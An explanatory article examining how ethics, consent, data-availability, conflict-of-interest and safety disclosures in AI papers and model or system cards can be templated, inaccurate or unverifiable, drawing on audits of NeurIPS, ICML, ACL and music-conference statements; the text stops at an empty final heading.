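# Boilerplate ethics, consent, availability, conflict and safety statements in AI papers and model documentation

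## What are these statements, and how can one fail?

A disclosure statement is a passage in which researchers or AI developers declare something about the ethics, data, interests or safety of their work. They usually write it because a conference, journal, hosting platform or law requests or requires it. A machine-learning paper may include a paragraph on its consequences for society, a note on ethics approval, a link to its code, a list of funders and several pages of yes-or-no answers about the work. A new model often comes with a document on its uses, limits and test results. Readers depend on these passages for facts they cannot easily check, such as whether the people in a dataset agreed to be in it, or whether anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

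Many of these statements read alike. A statement is boilerplate, or templated, when its wording would fit many other works unchanged, so a reader learns nothing about the work it appears in. Boilerplate is easy to notice, but a statement can also be wrong or impossible to check, and those faults may not be visible in the text.

### What authors declare in a paper

An impact statement, or broader impact statement, discusses a paper's possible consequences for society. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made it compulsory in 2020. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to cover "both positive and negative outcomes" and did not count the statement toward the eight-page limit. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the discussion did not apply. Reviewers could not get a paper rejected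 over its impact statement alone, but they could flag the paper on ethical grounds. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets.

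The requirement lasted one year. The next programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about their own paper. They now encouraged rather than required a discussion of societal impact, with the emphasis on negative consequences (Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2022), and the discussion had to fit within the page limit. The chairs stressed that answering "no" was acceptable, and they let authors omit the checklist from the published version.

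Authors no longer have that freedom. NeurIPS now publishes the checklist with the paper and rejects without review any submission that lacks it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, ends with a checklist of 16 questions, and the instructions call for a short justification even where the answer is "not applicable". ICML, another large machine-learning conference, offers authors a default impact sentence to copy. Language technology researchers who submit to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), fill in a form modelled largely on the NeurIPS one. The questions cover risks, licences, consent, ethics approval and the use of AI assistants. Authors who answer "yes" must name the section that holds the information, and those who answer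 "no" must give a reason or supply what is missing.

Ethics approval is permission from a review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, to do research on people. Consent is the agreement of the people themselves. According to Prunkl and colleagues, a board considers early on how a study will directly affect its participants, whereas authors write an impact statement about much wider consequences once the research is finished. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers who work with human participants to follow their institution's procedure or, where none exists, an informal equivalent such as review by their peers. A statement that a study passed ethics review can therefore mean that a full board approved it or that colleagues discussed it. NeurIPS also says that anyone who builds a dataset from real people's data should obtain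 their explicit consent or explain why that was impossible.

A data availability statement sets out whether and how readers can obtain the data behind a paper, and authors often add the same for code. NeurIPS strongly encourages releasing both but does not require it. In a competing-interest statement, authors disclose funding, jobs or other ties that could bias them. NeurIPS already required one in 2020. Its present rule covers the 36 months before submission and requires authors to disclose outside support for the work and any other financial relationship that people could perceive as influencing what they wrote. Scientific journals commonly ask for declarations on ethics, data and interests, a practice that AI conferences later adopted.

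### Documents that accompany models and datasets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. The model card has nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, training data, ethical considerations, and caveats. The central idea was to report test results by group, such as age or sex, because an average can hide a model's failures on some of the people it will affect. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts downloadable models and datasets, has since built the format into its site. Its 2022 *Model Card Guidebook* described model cards as standard practice at many large organisations, and came with a template and a tool for filling one in.

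The forerunner for datasets is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, a list of questions about a dataset, from why it was made to how it is maintained. Some of the questions concern consent. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarizes these as whether the people in the data knew it was being collected, whether they agreed to its collection and use, and whether they can later withdraw that agreement. Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend the questions as a checklist. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes a dataset card as a short document of the same type that covers the data's origin, collection method, representativeness and ethical issues. *MetaGAI* itself is a benchmark for software that writes model and data cards automatically, so the existence of a card no longer implies that a person considered its questions.

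A system card originally described a whole product rather than one model. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from Meta, said the card should give an overview of a system's components and how they interact. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article by tairc, keeps that distinction and lists routers, filters, external tools and monitoring among the parts a system card should identify. Leading AI developers now use the term for the long report, including safety tests, that a company publishes with a new model. In the documents that *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, while Google DeepMind calls its equivalent a model card and Meta calls its own a "Safety & Preparedness Report". These reports are usually based on a safety framework, the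 developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The law now requires some of these disclosures, for example in the European Union.

### Three failures

A statement can fail by being templated, inaccurate or unverifiable. Whether it is templated depends only on its wording. It is inaccurate if the paper, the files, the record or a new test contradicts it. It is unverifiable if a reader cannot confirm or refute it from what the authors have published or what anyone can obtain.

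A templated statement can be true. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements of all 1,898 papers from NeurIPS 2020 and judged that 185 of them, about 10%, effectively opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable". Opt-outs were most common among theory papers, occurring in a quarter of them. For a proof with no foreseeable application, "Not applicable" may well be the honest answer, and the conference had told authors they could give it.

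A specific statement can be false. On the first page of their paper, Patrawala and colleagues link to a repository with their code. In the checklist at the end, they answer "no" to the question on open access to data and code, and explain that they see no need to release it because the experiments are quick to write. This explanation is too specific to be boilerplate, but it contradicts the first page. They most likely wrote the answer for the submitted version and never updated it. The error is harmless, since it makes them look less open than they are, but a program that used checklist answers to count papers with public code would miss this one.

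An unverifiable statement appears in one of the two sample cards that Mitchell and colleagues drew up, for a classifier that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The card describes the training data as proprietary and including comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers. That is informative, and there is no reason to doubt it, but an outsider without the data cannot confirm it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

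The failures are independent, except that a reader who cannot check a statement also cannot show that it is inaccurate. False statements therefore go uncounted among the unverifiable ones, and any count of inaccurate statements is a minimum. Whether a statement can be checked also depends on who checks it and when. A reviewer may have code that the public never sees, and a link that works at publication may later break.

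### What an auditor can learn from each method

An audit is a systematic test of many statements against a stated standard. Auditors use several methods, and percentages from different methods do not mean the same thing.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a statement is present | How many authors did what the rule demands | Whether the statement is informative or true |
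| Comparing wording across works | How many statements share a template | Whether the shared sentence is true of each work; templates in paraphrase escape |
| Comparing the statement with the paper | Contradictions between the two | Which of the two is wrong; errors that the authors made in both places |
| Following links | Whether something exists at the address on that day | Whether the files are complete and produce the results |
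| Requesting the data | Whether this person got the data within the time allowed | Whether someone else, or a longer wait, would have succeeded |
| Re-running the test | Whether the reported result comes out again | Whether a mismatch comes from a false report, a different version or setting, or chance |

High rates of presence are easy to misread as good news about honesty. Suppose a thousand papers, of which 500 really have public code. If a code statement is voluntary, authors with code to show are more likely to write one: say 80% of them do, and 10% of the others write one anyway. That makes 400 true statements and 50 false ones, and a reader who sees a statement can be 89% confident that the code exists. Now let the conference reject every paper that lacks the sentence. Presence rises to 100%, all thousand papers carry the claim, and the reader's confidence falls to 50%, which is simply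 the share of papers with code. In the notation of probability, with *T* for "the claim is true" and *S* for "the statement is present":

P(*T* | *S*) = P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*S* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*S* | not *T*) P(not *T*)]

When P(*S* | *T*) and P(*S* | not *T*) are equal, as they are under a rule that everybody obeys, the right-hand side reduces to P(*T*), and the reader learns nothing about *T* from the presence of the statement. The numbers are made up, but the result holds for any others. A checklist reduces the problem because authors can answer "no", and their answer may then be informative, but only to the extent that they answer truthfully.

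Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, without reading the papers themselves. They use "compliance" to mean only that the authors ticked "yes". They could still catch some errors because the form has general questions with sub-questions, and authors who answer "no" to a general question cannot consistently answer "yes" to its sub-questions. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one such contradiction. The abstract gives 6%, which the counts in the body do not support. At least one answer in each contradiction must be wrong, but it is impossible to tell which from the form alone.

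Their method for judging explanations is weaker. They counted a reason for answering "no" as adequate if it ran to more than ten words, though they concede that a shorter one may be perfectly good. "All our data are synthetic" would therefore fail, while any reason of more than ten words would pass, even if it said nothing useful. They also did not analyse the sections that authors cited in support of a "yes", although they had linked the text to the answers. They do mention that some papers cite a limitations section as their discussion of risks, and that such a section sometimes covers only technical details, which can be discovered only by reading the paper.

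Even a careful reader can check little of what system cards report about safety tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They want independent auditors to interview staff and see model internals, training records and governance documents. They grade such audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the authors belong to organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing, but their point about access does not depend on that, because outsiders cannot re-run a test whose prompts, scoring and model version are secret.

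### Three invented statements put to the test

The following statements and the works they come from are invented. The first is from a purely theoretical paper, the second from a paper that introduces a dataset, and the last from a system card.

- *Invented, theory paper:* "This study involved no human participants and needed no ethics approval."
- *Invented, dataset paper:* "The linked repository holds all 4,812 customer-service dialogues and the script that scores them."
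- *Invented, system card:* "Two outside virologists spent 60 hours seeking dangerous instructions from the model and found that it gave no meaningful help."

The sentence about participants is templated because thousands of papers could use it unchanged. The auditor can check its accuracy from the paper alone, which contains proofs and a simulation on random numbers but no survey or annotators. Nothing contradicts the sentence, so it fails only one of the three tests, by being templated, and that does not harm readers.

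The sentence about the repository is specific and even gives the number of dialogues. An auditor who checks only that the statement is present, or that its link loads, will pass it. An auditor who opens the files will find 3,100 dialogues and no script. The statement is inaccurate, and the error came to light because the statement was easy to verify.

The sentence about the virologists is also specific, and nothing else in the card contradicts it. But it is unverifiable, because the card contains no names, prompts, transcripts or definition of "meaningful", and an outsider would need two virologists and the pre-release version of the model to repeat the exercise. A program that scored all three sentences for specificity would rank the theory paper's sentence last, although it is the only one a reader can confirm.

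A small change in the facts can change how a statement fails, even when its wording stays the same. If an appendix to the theory paper described 40 crowdworkers who rated the readability of its proofs, the sentence about participants would be both templated and inaccurate. An auditor who compared only wording would still classify it as harmless boilerplate. If someone with access to the developer's records found that the virologists had worked with an earlier, weaker version of the model, the claim in the system card would be inaccurate rather than unverifiable.

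## How many impact and ethics statements say anything specific?

None of the main studies of impact statements counts how many are boilerplate. They measure features that are easier to code: how long the statements are, how many authors opted out, which harms are mentioned and whether the statements propose to do anything about them. These counts give a fair idea of how much authors wrote, but they are a weaker guide to how much was left out, because that depends on what there was to report about each paper.

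### NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021

The 2020 conference is the best documented, because every accepted paper had to include a statement. Ashurst and colleagues found that the average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences, and that half had 138 words or fewer. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. Excluding that one, statements in language processing papers averaged 223 words, compared with only 166 in papers on computer vision, a field that includes face recognition.

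Ashurst and colleagues' figure of 10% for opt-outs depends partly on judgement. They assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones. Of these, 74 were ambiguous. Some authors, for example, wrote only that their method "brings risk". Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs. Counting none of them would have given a rate of 7%, and counting all of them 11%, so the figure is a good estimate of outright refusal. It doesn't measure boilerplate, because any generic statement of more than 60 words was counted as a genuine attempt.

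Affiliation made little difference to how often authors opted out. They did so in 11% of purely academic papers, 9% of those with both academic and industry authors, and 7% of purely industrial ones (only eight papers). The statements leaned towards benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement, and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call the method a crude proxy. It misses impacts described without the listed words, such as helping hospitals or policing a crowd.

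In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed 300 randomly chosen impact statements. The most common theme was efficiency, in 90 statements, followed by bias (72), robustness and reliability (64) and privacy (58). The environment came up in 30 and jobs in 19. Efficiency is mainly a technical benefit, and some authors never connected it to a consequence for anybody. In 193 statements (64%), authors indicated who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a domain such as healthcare. In only 31 did they mention when the effects might arrive, and they rarely did more than separate immediate effects from later ones.

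Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a scale from very general to very specific statements but do not count how many fall where. Near the specific end of their examples, one genetics paper says that polygenic scores, which estimate a person's traits or disease risk from DNA, are more accurate for people of European ancestry and could therefore widen health disparities. Near the general end, a paper on reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, lists benefits and then adds that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That caveat would fit every paper in the field, which makes it boilerplate even if nobody copied it.

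In 2021, when NeurIPS encouraged impact statements without requiring them, only a third of papers (768 of 2,334) had one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read a random 231 of these to see whom authors held responsible for preventing harm. Some authors left it to practitioners, who they said should use the method with "caution" or "care". Others attributed the problems to their subfield, arguing for example that clustering methods in general raise fairness and privacy problems and that their own paper added no new ones. A third group left it to future research. Liu and colleagues give no counts for these three groups, but they count the sources of harm that authors placed outside their own work: malicious users in 33 statements, flawed data or models supplied by others in 23, and use outside the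 intended setting in 41.

Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 26 of the 231 statements (11%) and carried one out in five (2%). At least 200 statements therefore offered no mitigation, although the conference's guidelines asked for it and these authors had chosen to write about impact. Even a sentence to the effect that people should ensure nobody uses the algorithm for any purpose with negative social impacts counted as a proposal. By contrast, a paper on training models across hospitals listed particular settings, such as a deeper network, that would make it harder to extract patients' data.

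### ICML's default sentence

By early 2024 ICML also required an impact statement, and it provided a standard sentence for authors with little to add. Authors who use it declare that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In its 2026 call for papers, ICML allows authors to use the sentence verbatim if the expected consequences are the well-established ones of advancing the field, but warns that the sentence will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review.

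NeurIPS had supplied a similar sentence in 2020, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and Nanayakkara and colleagues found authors repeating it. A critic can refute that sentence by naming one consequence the authors should have foreseen. Authors who use the ICML template acknowledge that their work has consequences and say only that they feel no need to highlight any, which almost no evidence could contradict.

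The default sentence is plainly the wrong choice for at least one kind of paper. In its ethics guidance, ICML tells authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement. If they use only the default sentence, they break this rule, and an auditor can tell from the paper alone.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers used the sentence between 2024 and 2026, though it would not be hard to make one. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, a 2026 analysis of authors' declarations about their use of AI, found the same declaration, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. A count of the ICML sentence would have to allow for variants. The version that circulated in early 2024 had "none which we feel" where the call for 2026 has "none of which we feel",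 so a search for either exact text would miss the other.

Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study of the 300 NeurIPS statements, quotes the early version in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). She found the sentence "slightly amusing" because it expresses what she would expect authors to be thinking even without a rule. She also found many of the NeurIPS statements fairly vacuous, because authors invoked privacy or fairness but did not engage with existing research on either.

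### Ethics statements in language technology and music

Ethics statements in ACL conference papers cover the conduct of the research as well as its consequences. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, collected 1,580 of them from papers published in 2022 and 2023 and sorted them into disclaimers, lists of concerns, lists of actions taken, advice to others, and mixtures of these. Disclaimers were the most common type. More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. Authors who raised concerns usually named bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact, and often softened them with "potential" or "possible". Only ten statements mentioned unemployment, though about a quarter of the non-professionals in the study's survey of 200 people raised it.

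Some disclaimers make specific claims. The category includes a promise to follow the ACL code of ethics, which would suit any paper, but also an assurance that annotators received fair pay, which is a factual claim about one project and could be false. Karamolegkou and colleagues' own ethics statement contains both generic and specific material. They close with the stock phrase that they foresee no major risks or ethical concerns, but a few lines earlier they report that their experiments took less than seven hours on a single graphics processor and show the calculation (four models, five runs each, at most 20 minutes a run).

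They also tested whether language models could extract the concerns automatically. In one example, a research team wrote that it foresaw no significant harm and that its work protected users' privacy. The correct answer was "no ethical concerns", but three of the four models listed privacy as a concern. An audit that relied on such models would credit authors with disclosures they never made. All four were small open models from 2024. Current models would probably handle the negation better, but anyone who automates such a count should test for this error first.

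*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of papers written under different rules on ethics statements. ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval, offered authors an optional extra page in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Six of those statements only reported ethics approval, and two only denied any problem or gave a history of the data. The other 29, from 22% of all the papers, discussed ethical implications. Thirteen of them raised copyright, eight the displacement of musicians and other workers, and three the effect on the climate.

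NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement. Of its 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or machine learning, 49 included one. Most statements were a single paragraph that followed the guidelines' wording, and few went beyond funding and recruitment. Barnett and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity, but authors largely answered what they were asked. The NIME guidelines ask about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and mention wider context only at the end. Several authors also discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers, which a count of ethics sections does not include.

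The third group consisted of 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of them with at least one industry author. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Only two of the thirteen discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of raising the subject. That is plausible, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap. The coding also contributes to it. Six other statements addressed whether the authors had acquired their data legally, so eight of the thirteen touched on the legal position of the training data. Most of the six did not admit that there could be a problem. The clearest omission in the sample is the paper on VampNet, which has no ethics statement even though the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs.

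### When "nothing to report" is the right answer

It is tempting to infer from a templated statement that its authors were negligent. The inference needs a further premise, that the paper had something specific to report. Combining the two questions gives four cases:

| | Paper has something specific to report | Paper has nothing specific to report |
|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | Informative | Padding |
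| Templated statement | Omission | Correct answer |

Audits of wording count how many statements are generic and how many are specific. A charge of negligence applies only to generic statements that omit something the paper should have disclosed, and the number of those cannot be determined from the total number of generic statements.

Ashurst and colleagues found that the high opt-out rate among theory papers at NeurIPS 2020 extended to optimization (24%), the mathematics of finding best solutions, but fell to 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. This offers some support for the view that authors opted out because an impact statement didn't apply to their work, since one would expect similar rates across fields if laziness were the only reason. About 49 theory papers and six applications papers opted out, and an auditor looking for negligence should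 start with the six. The pattern does not prove that the theorists were right to opt out, because they may care less about the exercise or may have been more likely to use an exemption that the conference had written with them in mind.

Describing work as theoretical doesn't settle whether it has consequences worth discussing. In 27 statements from the sample of 300, authors argued that their work was theoretical and so had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In 30 others, authors also described their work as theoretical, or its effects as indirect, but still found something to discuss. One team thought its results could guide the design of tools that keep people's online activity from leaking private information. Perhaps the authors who saw no consequences gave up too early. Some of the others may also have been straining to fill a compulsory section, in which case their statements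 count as padding. Readers can't determine whether either explanation is right from the statements alone.

A second defence is that any single paper contributes little. Researchers who modestly improved an existing method often wrote that their work made nothing new possible. Liu and colleagues treat this as a way of denying or passing on responsibility. It can be, but it is also often an accurate description of a single paper, and if a thousand papers each repeated the general risks of image generation, readers would learn nothing after the first. Barnett and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they note that authors could mention unfair competition for artists as a harm in all 25 prominent papers. If they all did so in general terms, the result would be 25 interchangeable statements, the formulaic writing that Barnett and colleagues want to avoid. The defence fails when a paper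 does change something, for example by making a method much cheaper or releasing a working tool.

Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts by citing critical research on similar work. A commenter replied that empty statements would do less harm, because under this proposal authors would copy the same citations from paper to paper regardless of their quality, whereas a vacuous statement "merely wastes time". This is a fair warning about forcing people to be specific, but the commenter overlooks a problem with empty statements. When careful authors with nothing to report use the same sentence as careless authors with plenty to report, readers learn nothing from it, even when it is honest.

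An audit would have to judge each paper independently of its impact statement to separate omissions from correct answers. Readers who know the subfield could read each paper without its impact section and decide whether it raises anything specific. They would need written criteria, such as whether the work uses personal or copyrighted data, names an application, or releases a model that others can run. At least two people should judge each paper, and the auditors should publish how often they agreed, because reasonable readers will differ over what is foreseeable. The sample must include papers with specific statements, or the auditors will miss the statements that are padding. They would also have to search the whole paper for a discussion before recording it as missing. This would establish an omission, but negligence also requires that the authors could have known better at the time. One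 reasonable test is whether other authors in the same subfield had already named the risk.

Auditors can avoid much of this work by choosing a field in which every paper has something to report. A 2026 audit examined 54 papers that introduce AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses. A criminal could point such an agent at a system whose owner never agreed to a test, so no author in this field can truthfully say the work has no particular risks. The auditors scored what each paper reported about ethics anywhere in its text. Authors recognised the potential for misuse in 31 papers (57%) but reported a concrete measure against it in only eight (15%). Of the 31 papers that named the risk, seven included a concrete measure, nine offered only general advice to defenders, and 15 had neither. By contrast, 91% of all the papers described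 some protection for the authors' own laboratory.

Most of these papers predate the stricter ethics rules that leading security conferences introduced for 2026, so few of their authors were ignoring an instruction. Some probably did more than they reported. Half of the papers had no public source code or prompts, which makes misuse harder, but authors described this as a security measure in only 7% of papers. The number of papers with some countermeasure rises from eight to 38 on the most generous assumptions, which count all unreleased code as a deliberate precaution and general advice as a countermeasure.

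## Do checklist answers match what is in the paper?

Authors can choose what to discuss in an impact statement, but a checklist has fixed questions, and answering "yes" often means claiming that a particular section contains certain information. Anyone with the paper can check this by reading the section, but hardly anyone has done so on a large scale. Most studies analyse only the answers, and the few that go further deal with code rather than ethics.

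### How the ACL checklist works

The Responsible NLP checklist, which ACL Rolling Review uses for all submissions, has five parent questions and 18 sub-questions. Part A applies to every paper. In the other parts, the parent question determines whether the sub-questions apply. Jinnath and Zhao found contradictions in 15.5% of main-track checklists from EMNLP 2025, and the last column shows where those contradictions occurred.

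| Part | Parent question | Sub-questions | Checklists with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (mandatory for all) | Limitations; risks | 0 |
| B | Did the authors use or create artifacts, such as code, data or models? | Citation; licence; intended use; personal or offensive content; documentation; statistics | 171 (9.5%) |
| C | Did they run computational experiments? | Computing resources; set-up; statistics on the results; software settings | 50 (2.8%) |
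| D | Did they use human annotators or participants? | Instructions; recruitment and pay; consent; ethics approval; demographics | 77 (4.3%) |
| E | Did they use AI assistants? | Details of the use | 12 (0.7%) |

If a team paid students to rate summaries, it answers "yes" to the parent question in part D and must then support each "yes" or "no" to the five sub-questions. "Not applicable" needs no explanation. If the team used no annotators, it answers "no" to the parent question and "no" or "not applicable" to the sub-questions, all without explanation.

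Answering "no" to a checklist question is not grounds for rejection, but ACL Rolling Review rejects without review any submission whose authors systematically fail to give section references or reasons for their answers. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), it announced that it would publish the answers with accepted papers and warned that incorrect or misleading answers could also lead to rejection.

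Contradictions are most common in part B, where the parent answer is probably the wrong one. Most language research uses artifacts of some kind, and authors who say they documented a dataset presumably have one. The same mistake could matter more in part D, because a reviewer who sees "no" at the top may skip the answer on ethics approval underneath.

### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao collected 73,922 answers, 23 from each of 3,214 papers. They used a language model to extract the answers from the forms, and found three errors when they checked 2,911 extracted items by hand. In the main track, 57.8% of answers were "yes", 11.3% "no" and 30.9% "not applicable". The published forms also have a symbol for a box left empty, but these three shares add up to 100%, so any empty boxes must have been counted in one of them. The 1,405 papers in Findings, a companion volume for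 accepted papers outside the main programme, had a slightly lower share of "yes" answers (55.5%) and a higher share of contradictory checklists (18.1%).

Jinnath and Zhao's best-known result concerns the reasons given for answering "no". In the main track, 2,074 such answers required a reason. Authors left 213 reasons (10%) empty and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721, which together make up about 45%. The two groups should not be added together, because an empty reason always breaks the rule, while a short one may still be an explanation. Their own appendix reproduces "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, though at eight words it falls in the short group.

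Long reasons can also be poor. In their 16-word example of an adequate reason, a paper's authors explain that licensing does not apply because they neither use nor release datasets or models. Yet the analysis included only authors who had said they did use or create artifacts, and if the artifact was code, it needs a licence too. In their published checklist, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) answered "no" on risks because they did not believe that collecting their dataset raised any concerns. This reason is long enough to pass, but a reader would have to know the dataset to judge whether it is right. The 10% is therefore a firm minimum for inadequate reasons, but the true figure could be above or below 45%.

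The finding on risks needs more correction. Jinnath and Zhao write that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. That would be about 960 of the main-track papers, but they count only 223 "no" answers, or 12%. The 53% almost certainly includes "not applicable" answers, which would account for the other 740 or so papers, though they never say so. A "no" also isn't a claim that the work carries no risks, because the question is whether the authors discussed any.

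"Not applicable" may often be the right answer to the question about risks. ACL Rolling Review's guidance says that many papers are expected to be foundational research without a particular application, and it encourages authors to discuss risks if they can see a path to one. But authors who prefer to avoid the subject can give the same answer, and the form doesn't require them to explain it. Garg, Prasad and colleagues (2025) answered "not applicable" on risks and left the explanation blank in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their paper on evaluating AI-generated peer reviews. Their topic has an obvious practical use, so a sentence of explanation would have helped.

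Jinnath and Zhao also report that "yes" answers were more than three and a half times rarer in part D, on annotators, consent and ethics approval, than elsewhere. They treat this as low compliance, but they divide by all papers, including those with no annotators or participants. If a third of papers used annotators and all of those reported everything, the rate would still be only 33%. Jinnath and Zhao do not give the useful figure, which is the rate among authors who answered "yes" to the parent question.

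Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, avoided this mistake in an audit of the papers themselves. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. For each task they computed

reporting score = applicable details reported / applicable details

so that a task with a single annotator, for example, lost nothing for failing to report agreement between annotators. Papers frequently covered recruitment and the amount of material annotated, but often omitted pay, training, language proficiency and demographics. Reporting improved over the period, although that alone does not show that the checklist, introduced partway through, was the cause.

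Part D covers both pay and demographics, so there are real gaps in what authors report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not look at checklist answers, but they have released their data, as have Jinnath and Zhao. Someone could combine the two datasets to find authors at EMNLP 2025 who answered "yes" on pay but did not report it in the paper. They would have to reread each apparent mismatch, because the language model agreed only moderately with expert labels (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although human annotators agreed with each other no better.

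### Counting section references

For the "yes" answers, Jinnath and Zhao calculated a concentration score:

concentration score = total section references / unique sections cited

Garg and colleagues, for example, cited "Section 3, 4 and 5" for each of seven questions (21 references), Section 5 alone for an eighth, and Appendix A.2 for four questions on annotators. That is 26 references to four different places, for a score of 26/4 = 6.5. Including their mentions of the limitations and acknowledgements sections lowers the score to 28/6, or about 4.7.

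The median score in the main track was 2.25. Jinnath and Zhao labelled the 132 checklists (7%) with scores above 4 as problematic because they take a lot of work to verify. That label is fair for some of the references above. For example, a reader who wants to know how much computing power Garg and colleagues used has to search three whole sections.

The score does not measure whether the answers are right. The four references to Appendix A.2 raise it, although one appendix with everything about the annotators would be easiest for readers. ACL Rolling Review explicitly allows authors to cite one section for several questions. Answering all five questions in part D by citing one complete appendix would score 5, while citing five different sections that all lacked the information would score 1. The score also depends on whether authors write "Section 3" or distinguish 3.1 from 3.2.

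Researchers usually name and cite their datasets where they describe the experiment, so it is natural for them to point to the same section for the creators of their artifacts and for their experimental set-up. Jinnath and Zhao, however, see this overlap as further evidence of carelessness.

A better test would be to read a random sample of the cited sections and count how many contain what the authors said they contain. This should be feasible, since Jinnath and Zhao retrieved the text for 90.9% of references. The question on limitations would be the least interesting to check. Garg and colleagues and Ou and colleagues both answer it with the sentence "This paper has a Limitations section", which establishes only that the heading exists. The identical wording suggests that the submission system supplies it.

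### Answers and acceptance in 2020 and 2021

The EMNLP 2025 data cover only accepted papers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) uses anonymous checklist answers for 10,405 submissions, including rejected ones, to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Those conferences used an older form with 17 or 18 items on reproducibility, depending on the conference.

When submissions were grouped by their number of "yes" answers, the groups with more had higher acceptance rates. The number of "yes" answers accounted for 53% of the variation in acceptance rate between groups (*r*² = 0.53), or 22% to 46% within individual conferences. These percentages describe groups, and the difference associated with a single answer was small. Averaged over all items, submissions that answered "yes" had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the mean, and those that answered "no" had one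 0.7 points below it. The figures don't show that reporting more gets a paper accepted, because careful researchers may both report more and do better work.

The pattern did not hold for the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item, which had acceptance rates between 3 and 10 points below the average for their conference. In total, 848 submissions (8.2%) had the same response to every item, whether "yes", "no", "not applicable" or, at the one conference that permitted it, a blank. Their acceptance rate was 8.1 points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were clicking through the form. Answering "yes" to every item is suspicious because one item concerned newly collected data, and more than half of all submissions had none. Still, every "yes" could be true for a thorough paper with a new dataset.

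The item on whether a paper describes its model or method served as a kind of attention check. Nearly every paper does, so nearly every author should answer "yes", and 96.3% did. The item helps identify people who ticked "no" or "not applicable" without reading, but not the far larger number who ticked "yes" without reading.

The most credible answers are probably those that made authors look worse. In about 650 submissions, authors admitted collecting new data without describing how. Reviewers had little to assess when authors had not shared the data either, yet conferences still accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% overall. Magnusson and colleagues could not check the other answers and urged conferences to publish checklists so that readers could hold authors to their answers.

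### Comparing answers with submissions and code

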